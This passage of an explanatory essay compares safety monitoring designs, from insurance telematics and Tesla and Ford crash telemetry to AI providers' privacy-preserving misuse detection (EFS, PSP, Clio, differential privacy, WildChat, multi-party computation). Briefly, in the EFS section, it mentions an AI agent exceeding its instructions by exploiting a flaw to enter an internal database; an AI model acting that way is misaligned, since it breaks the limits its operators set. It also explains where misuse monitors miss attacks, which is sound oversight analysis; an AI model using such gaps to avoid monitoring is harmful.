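Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined drove more carefully while the device was in the car. To separate the two effects, Jin and Vasserman compared monitored drivers' claims during the programme with the same drivers' claims afterwards, and adjusted for any change among drivers who hadn't taken part. They found that monitoring made drivers about 30% safer while it lasted.

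In the first six months, monitored drivers filed about 1.4 fewer claims per 100 drivers than otherwise similar unmonitored drivers, when the average was around five. About 0.9 of that difference came from changes in their driving, and the remaining 0.5 from their being safer drivers to begin with. An insurer that used only their monitored driving to estimate everyone's risk would underestimate it for both reasons. It would even be wrong about how the same people would drive a year later.

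The right to withdraw made the remaining sample less typical too. Of the drivers who started, 27% didn't finish. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Their claims were only 4% below those of drivers who had stayed out of the monitoring. People should be able to change their minds, but when they leave because of what the monitoring has revealed, researchers lose some of the cases they most need.

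Drivers' claims rose again once monitoring ended. The insurer kept giving the monitored group an average discount of about 7% and rarely raised anyone's price because of a bad score. The scores remained useful for predicting claims, as drivers whose score was one standard deviation worse than average filed 29% more in the next six months. Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers and the insurer together gained $13.30 a year per customer from the programme, and that 64% of this came from safer driving during monitoring.

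The discount worked, but the drivers who accepted it did not represent the rest well. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as a $93 charge, and that safer drivers disliked it less. They also modelled a rule that would make the insurer share its monitoring data with competitors. Under that rule, the insurer would have less reason to pay for the data, fewer people would join, and consumers would be worse off.

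These results don't carry over directly to AI services. The insurer paid more to people who drove well, which attracted good drivers, whereas OpenAI gives the same free tokens whether a prompt is harmless or worrying. Organisations that accept the tokens may differ from others mainly in how much they need the money or how confidential their work is, so it's harder to predict which way their data is biased. But users may well act differently when they know the provider is monitoring them. Someone embarrassed about a medical question might leave out the symptom that matters most, and the provider would then see the model answer the incomplete question adequately.

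### Crashes the carmaker never hears about

Consent only permits a company to collect a record, but a car, for example, still has to record the right event and send it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined this problem in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot.

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic safety device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism in the bonnet that protects pedestrians. In 2021, airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police reported, which suggests that Tesla's telemetry misses most minor crashes. That figure covers all makes of car and counts only airbag deployments, so it isn't an estimate of the share of crashes Tesla receives data on.

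Telemetry can miss even severe crashes, because a car can't send data if it has no mobile signal or if the crash destroys its antenna. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry hadn't reported, and concluded that the actual crash rate was uncertain.

Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so counting reports alone would have made Tesla look worse partly because it had better telemetry. NHTSA avoided this by also examining how the crashes happened.

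Drivers who shared data with Ford couldn't assume that the company would notice if they crashed. After fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that involved Ford's BlueCruise system, the NTSB (2026), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised manufacturers for not knowing enough about crashes in cars with partial automation. Ford had set up its telemetry programmes to evaluate the driving system, and the NTSB found that they didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators contacted it, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

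A company can also receive a record and fail to count it properly. During a separate investigation of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period NHTSA studied.

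Missing crashes matter most when a company uses its data to advertise safety. If a fleet has 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and the manufacturer counts all the miles but learns of only 18 crashes, the cars look more than five times as safe as they are. A fair comparison would also count the same kind of crash for other cars. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, citing Reuters, argued in a June 2026 letter that Tesla had instead compared airbag crashes in its own cars with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, a broader category (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

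The senators also objected to how Tesla decides whether FSD was involved in a crash. Tesla counts a crash if FSD was active within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers badly and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, it counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. Even when a company has a perfect recording, which harms get counted depends partly on how the company defines them.

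### Gaps that wider consent would not close

Even if every customer agreed to monitoring and every log arrived intact, providers would still miss a good deal of harm. Some of it comes from open-weight models, which a person can run on his own computer with no provider to ask for his consent. Stein and colleagues point out that if he rents a server instead, the cloud company still has records. They also suggest using watermarks and other marks of origin to help find AI-generated material online. This could catch a flood of fake news articles, but not a private conversation about how to poison someone. A person who controls the software can also often turn a watermark off.

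People can also move to a service that doesn't monitor them. If a provider makes monitoring compulsory and the number of misusers in its logs falls from 1,000 to 400, the other 600 may have given up or may be doing the same thing on another service. The provider can't tell from its logs whether it has reduced harm or only moved it elsewhere. Innocent customers leave too. If a law firm takes its work to an unlogged service, the provider won't learn about the contracts its model misread.

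Governments that rely on companies' goodwill have a similar problem. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary cooperation may produce selection bias over which companies share the most information. Governments could then learn very little about careless companies, because most of their information would come from careful ones.

Other harms happen outside the conversation. If a woman acts on a wrong answer about her mother's medicines, her mother may end up in hospital. The injury won't appear in the conversation log, and the hospital may have no record of the wrong answer, so someone has to connect the two. Stein and colleagues compare this with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration, which links a drug's effects across the population with what individual doctors observe, and can then add a warning to the label or withdraw the drug.

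Harm can also be invisible in any one company's records. If many employers screen CVs with the same model, and it undervalues people with a certain kind of name, an applicant could be turned down for 20 jobs because of their name. Each employer's log would show one ordinary rejection. The applicant's consent to monitoring wouldn't help unless someone could combine the 20 logs, and even the combined logs wouldn't show how long the applicant was out of work.

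Slow social effects are even harder to find in logs. For example, junior programmers who use AI every day might become worse at finding faults without it, even if every session had a polite user and a correct answer. To detect this, a researcher would have to test their skills over several years and compare the results with those of people who used AI less, some of whom wouldn't appear in any provider's logs. Detecting job losses or widening income gaps would require similar comparisons.

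### What partial records can still reveal

Defenders of voluntary monitoring can reply that one report is enough to reveal a fault, as the Go team's volunteers showed. The provider can then fix it for everyone, including those who refused monitoring.

A provider that monitors only some cases can still record faults that recur often. If it monitors a random 10% of the cases in which a fault occurs, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of recording at least one of 30 cases. When the share of cases monitored, c, is low, a fault has to occur about 3/c times before the provider can be 95% sure of having recorded it at least once. When c is 60%, four occurrences are enough.

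Thirty occurrences may be acceptable if each means someone loses an afternoon's work, but not if each could kill someone. The calculation also holds only if someone recognises the case when it appears. And if everyone affected by a particular harm has refused monitoring or uses a local model, the provider won't record it however often it happens.

Car regulators have used incomplete data to find serious faults. Before August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those 109, the driver would have had at least five seconds. NHTSA didn't need to know what share of all Autopilot crashes it had found to conclude that Autopilot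 did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023.

NHTSA's investigation of FSD relies on even fewer cases. Among about 2.4 million cars, it identified nine crashes in which conditions such as glare or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't recognise that its cameras couldn't see properly, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla began working on an update the day after it reported one of the nine crashes, a fatal one, but estimates that the update might have made a difference in only three of them.

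NHTSA requires manufacturers to report qualifying crashes whether they learn of them through telemetry or from customers, lawsuits or the press, as its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains. AI providers could likewise learn of harms from complaints, doctors and outside researchers, including harms to people who never agreed to share a log.

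NHTSA calls its crash reports an "early-warning mechanism" and says the programme isn't currently designed for comparing crash rates. Markey and Blumenthal accept that description but think it confirms the problem, because companies promote their cars with safety statistics that the regulator lacks the data to check. They want manufacturers to report how many cars they operate, how far those cars travel, and dangerous events that don't end in a crash.

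In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of this information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requires the company to report its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA can use those figures to calculate known crashes per mile in each mode, but it will still have to find out how many crashes Tesla doesn't know about.

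## Monitoring designs that ask users to give up less

The mileage figures that NHTSA requested from Tesla are totals, so they can improve a safety estimate without showing where anyone drove. AI providers can also learn about safety from data that reveals less about individuals, or analyse logs that someone else keeps. The designs differ in who stores the conversations, who can decrypt them, what software reads them, what information leaves the system and who investigates a warning. Each design makes some problems harder to detect.

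### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic created Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in response to businesses that objected to its 30-day retention rule. Under EFS, a customer such as a bank keeps its prompts and Claude's responses in its own cloud account. It can encrypt them with its own keys, decide which employees may open them, and record who does. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage.

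Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic, adding new records as old ones drop out. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the storage period as 30 days, the same as under the old rule. If someone tried stolen login details on 40 servers over three weeks, the systems could still compare all 40 attempts. The software looks for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to enter an internal database.

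The bank's security team can collect the resulting Safety Cases from its storage or have them sent to the system that handles its other security alerts. The cases don't include the conversations, so an investigator has to look them up herself. She may find that the user is a thief or a colleague whose job is to test those servers.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data stays within that company's environment. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon therefore doesn't have to trust another company with them.

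In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a law firm that hears another firm "has EFS" should ask which ones it turned on. More reassuringly, Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review conversations in the November beta.

EFS probably makes it harder to detect an attack spread across several customers. If a thief steals keys from five companies and makes eight attempts with each, each company's storage holds only a fifth of the attack. Anthropic would have to compare signals from all five to see the whole attack, but its announcement describes flags going directly to each customer.

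EFS also doesn't help against a company that exists to commit fraud, because the alerts would go to the fraudsters. Against such a company, Anthropic has to rely mainly on deciding who is eligible and on the classifiers that check each request as it arrives.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began offering Private Safety Processing (PSP) to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the Florida consultancy Convective that draws on OpenAI's implementation guide. Like EFS, PSP can use storage the customer controls, but it seems to store fewer conversations.

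As Convective describes it, the system selects an interaction if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy picks it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location. If the customer turns on its own encryption keys, OpenAI can't decrypt a record with its key alone.

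This selection keeps most conversations out of storage, but it could weaken detection. Suppose the classifier refers none of the man's 40 login attempts, and the system samples 1% of requests at random. It then has only about a 6% chance of storing at least two of his attempts, the minimum for any comparison. At a sampling rate of 10%, the chance would be about 92%. To judge how well PSP protects it, a customer therefore needs to know the sampling rate and how readily the classifier refers a request.

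When the automated review finds a risk, only the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff see its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. They could tell from a label such as "credential theft, high severity" that something may be wrong, but not whether the servers involved belonged to a security tester's clients.

If the customer wants to appeal, it can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI. But a law firm might feel that it had little choice if OpenAI had suspended its access in the middle of a case. The firm would have to persuade OpenAI without the documents or show them to strangers it hadn't wanted to see them.

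OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing (PSP) for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper for details of a variant called Private Retention. OpenAI can impose this variant on individual customers, and under it OpenAI itself holds the encrypted logs, which may include flagged content and a sample of requests. A customer that sees "Private Safety Processing" in a contract should therefore check which version it is getting to find out who stores the data.

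The table compares EFS with the version of PSP that preserves zero data retention (ZDR).

| | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| What the system stores | A rolling window of traffic | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sample includes |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer holds a necessary key, if it chooses this option |
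| What reads the content | Automated systems, run by Amazon or Google on their platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What leaves | A Safety Case for the customer, without prompts or responses | An alert for the customer, and its category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert |
| What is harder to detect | Attacks across several customers, and misuse by the customer itself | Patterns among requests that the system never selected |

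Neither design helps consumers directly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP does not change the data settings of ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

### Why customers still have to trust the software

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Software can't find patterns in conversations it can't read, so the provider's software needs standing permission to decrypt and read them. A customer that holds the keys could in principle withdraw that permission, but would then presumably lose access to the model too.

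The article also criticizes both companies for not disclosing exactly what their software treats as unsafe. A drug company can't easily tell whether its ordinary research on viruses will trigger a biological weapons alert. Publishing all the rules would help attackers get around them, but a provider could give customers examples and report how often its alerts are wrong.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research is less worried about whether such a system can work than about the difficulty of checking what it does. Security teams have long relied on signals derived from data, he says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on PSP. He also points out that ZDR doesn't remove the work of investigating incidents. The bank must now staff a queue of alerts that the provider's reviewers would otherwise have read.

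Part of the checking can be technical. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, explores encryption, *confidential computing* and *remote attestation* as ways to give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a sealed part of its memory that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. In remote attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of the program it is running. The customer's system compares it with an approved program's fingerprint and releases the decryption key only if they match.

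This would stop the provider from secretly swapping an attack detector for a program that copies documents. But the fingerprint shows only which program is running, so someone still has to read the code to confirm it does what the provider claims. Every update changes the fingerprint, and a provider may need to update its detector quickly when attackers find a way around it. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundaries of trust.

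An independent audit could answer some of these doubts for customers that can't inspect the code themselves. Neither company had published one when the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, which was before EFS and PSP were available. Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta in late November quotes an approving Cisco engineer but doesn't mention an audit.

OpenAI has moved a little closer to an outside audit. In November it announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). That could include PSP, but a general evaluation of how well OpenAI detects misuse wouldn't necessarily test whether its software can leak a bank's files. A useful audit would involve trying to extract readable content from the system and publishing the result.

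### Clio and summaries of groups

A provider doesn't always need to know who said what. For example, it can use summaries of many conversations to find out how often people ask about mixing medicines. Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in a 2024 paper.

First, a language model reads each conversation and extracts facts such as the topic and language, following instructions to leave out identifying details. It might summarize the woman's question about her mother's tablets as "asks whether two medicines are safe together". Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a model writes a title and description, again without private information, and arranges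 the groups into broader categories. Another automated check looks for any remaining identifying details. Anthropic's analysts can then browse the groups instead of reading the chats.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial multilingual conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. It may do worse on real conversations, which are messier and often cover more than one topic. To test privacy, the researchers used a language model to rate how much identifying information remained after each stage, and it found almost none in the final groups. However, this model may miss the same clues as the models it checks, and Clio has no mathematical guarantee against this.

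Clio still helps detect some misuse. It found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation had looked like a violation, but together they did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also helped Anthropic find harmless conversations, such as fantasy role-play, that its classifiers had wrongly flagged.

Anthropic could remove the spammers, though, only because it had kept the link between the group and their accounts. The minimum group size protects someone with a rare illness, whose question would otherwise form a recognisable group of one, but it would also hide an attacker who works alone. A provider can lower the minimum for its security team, but the team then sees material that is closer to an individual's conversation.

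Clio also changes less for users than its privacy protections might suggest. Fewer people see the conversations, but Anthropic keeps both the text and the keys, its models read every conversation it analyses, and a court could obtain the text. A provider could protect privacy better by analysing each conversation soon after it ends, keeping the summary and deleting the text. It could then no longer search the text for faults that nobody had thought to include in the summary.

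### Differential privacy and one noisy answer

*Differential privacy* provides the guarantee that Clio lacks. It limits how much any published result can reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, shows how this works. Suppose a provider wants to know what share of its users ask about medicines. Each user's device flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the device reports the truth. If it lands tails, the device flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

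A user who did ask about medicines reports "yes" 75% of the time, and one who didn't reports "yes" 25% of the time. If p is the true share, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.25 + 0.5p. So if 3,000 of 10,000 devices report "yes", the provider can estimate that

p = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

The provider gets a useful figure but can't be sure of any individual's true answer, because any "yes" may have come from the coins. The two probabilities differ by a factor of three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

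The noise raises the margin of error here to about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if everyone had reported the truth, so the provider needs about nine times as many people for the same accuracy. The provider also can't keep asking the same people with new coin flips. After 20 reports, someone whose true answer is "yes" will have reported "yes" about 15 times, and someone whose true answer is "no" will have done so about five times, so the provider can work out both people's true answers.

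The method is almost useless for finding an attacker. Suppose 1,000 of a million users misuse a service, and every device follows the coin-flip procedure. About 250,500 devices will report "yes", but only 750 of those will belong to misusers. Picking one of the "yes" reports gives an investigator about a one in 334 chance of finding a misuser, compared with one in 1,000 if she picked a user at random. The overall misuse rate can't be estimated reliably either, because the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points and the true rate is only 0.1%. An attacker who controls his own device could also make it send a false report.

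The provider gets much more accurate figures if it collects the true answers and adds noise only to the total. With the same ε, the noise would typically change a count of 1,000 misusers by only about one. But the provider then holds everyone's true answers, which the user's coin was meant to prevent. This version protects users from people who read the published statistics, but users have to trust the provider.

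Noise matters more in small groups, such as the applicants for a job at one company. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which measures of fairness stayed reliable with 1,000 people at an ε of about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 people at an ε of about 0.05. A small employer won't have that many applicants, and may need exact figures that no one can trace to a person.

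### Donated conversations

Another way to collect less data from the public is to rely on a small group of people who have agreed to share a lot. Wenting Zhao and colleagues did this with WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. Anyone can read the published conversations, so nobody has to apply to OpenAI for data or trust its account of what the data shows.

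WildChat's users didn't need an account, and its researchers used software to remove personal details and replaced IP addresses with codes. But in a 2024 study, *Trust No Bot*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found many sensitive disclosures in the conversations. Identifying information appeared in unexpected places, including 48% of the translation requests they examined. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation may reveal the name of its writer, who never agreed to donate anything. Mireshghallah and colleagues also warned that removing names doesn't remove sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences or drug use.

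Donation is also hard to reverse, because the researchers can delete a conversation from their own copy of the dataset but not from the copies other people have downloaded. WildChat's users agreed before they started typing, so they had to predict what they would later reveal. A provider could instead ask after a conversation ends, show the user the text and let her remove parts of it. That would be closer to informed consent, although people would probably withhold the conversations they found most embarrassing.

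Bias in donated data can also make users look badly behaved. In WildChat, a collection of donated chatbot conversations, more than 10% of users' messages were toxic by the researchers' measure. The researchers suggested that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that required registration. The chatbot was also on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers. Misuse rates in a collection like this therefore don't carry over to other services.

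### Sharing data that nobody can read alone

With *multi-party computation*, people could contribute to a safety measurement without giving any single organisation their readable data. Several organisations each hold part of the data in scrambled form and calculate a result together. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses this method to measure pay gaps by sex and race without making employers reveal their private figures.

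He and colleagues apply the idea to AI hiring tools. After a hiring decision, an applicant gives a trusted third party a number x that encodes a sensitive fact, such as ethnicity. The third party picks a secret random number r and creates two shares, x + r and x − r. It keeps one and sends the other to the hiring company. If x is 3 and r is 41, the shares are 44 and −38. Neither share reveals x by itself, but their average is 3.

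The organisations use a protocol that works on the hidden values, and they never average the shares openly. The protocol can calculate, for example, the proportion of each ethnic group that got an interview. If 30% of one group and 20% of another were interviewed, the *demographic disparity* is ten percentage points. The calculation adds no noise, so it can work with fewer applicants than differential privacy can. The protocol could also combine the records of 20 employers that screen CVs with the same model.

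But in this version, the third party sees the applicant's ethnicity before it splits the number into shares, so the applicant has to trust it to delete the original and the random number. Creating the shares on his own device would be safer. The two organisations could also cooperate and combine their shares to recover his ethnicity, and a result for a group of one would reveal that person's outcome however carefully they calculated it.

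The method also needs applicants who are willing to take part. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed the answers of 795. They recruited 300 extra non-white participants because the first group was mostly white. The survey explained the method with pictures, and participants had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing. Participants then went through five rounds, in each of which they chose between two versions of the scheme or rejected both. They also ranked the features directly and rated each option.

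Participants' choices didn't match their rankings. When asked directly, they ranked the privacy mechanism first, giving it 19.1% of the total importance and payment 7.8%. When they chose between complete schemes, payment came first at 23.6%, though the most offered was a $5 gift card, and the privacy mechanism fell to 15.1%. This resembles the experiment in which students gave away their friends' addresses for a pizza, although participants here were choosing only about their own data.

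The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 ("least acceptable") to 100 ("most acceptable"), with 50 as neutral. A rating of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of people would take part.

| Option | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No payment | 40 |
| $1 gift card | 59 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |
| Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| The same, with the data split between organisations | 86 |
| A commercial company stores the data | 57 |
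| A research centre stores the data | 77 |

Splitting the data raised acceptance by 10 points, while storing it with a research centre instead of a commercial company raised acceptance by 20. An AI provider that wants volunteers might therefore gain more by having a university store the data than by improving the mathematics that protects it. Participants also preferred monitoring by auditors and regulators to monitoring by the companies that develop hiring tools, by 74 to 64.

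More surprisingly, participants were more willing to share when the scheme collected more data. Their average rating was 67 for a scheme that collected only demographic data, and 75 when it also collected their qualifications and the hiring decision. The researchers suggest that participants thought the extra data would contribute more to fairness. They may be right, since an auditor needs to know people's qualifications to tell whether equally qualified people were treated equally. But willingness to share is a poor reason to collect data the calculation doesn't need, as Cox recognised when someone suggested collecting more from Go's volunteers.

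Non-white participants rated ordinary anonymisation and encryption at 80, compared with 74 among white participants. This is encouraging for fairness monitoring, which fails if the people most exposed to discrimination don't take part. However, all the participants had already chosen to join a paid survey platform, 74% had been to university, and the schemes they judged were hypothetical. A real applicant would have to disclose their ethnicity while still looking for work, and might worry that the employer would find out whether they had agreed.
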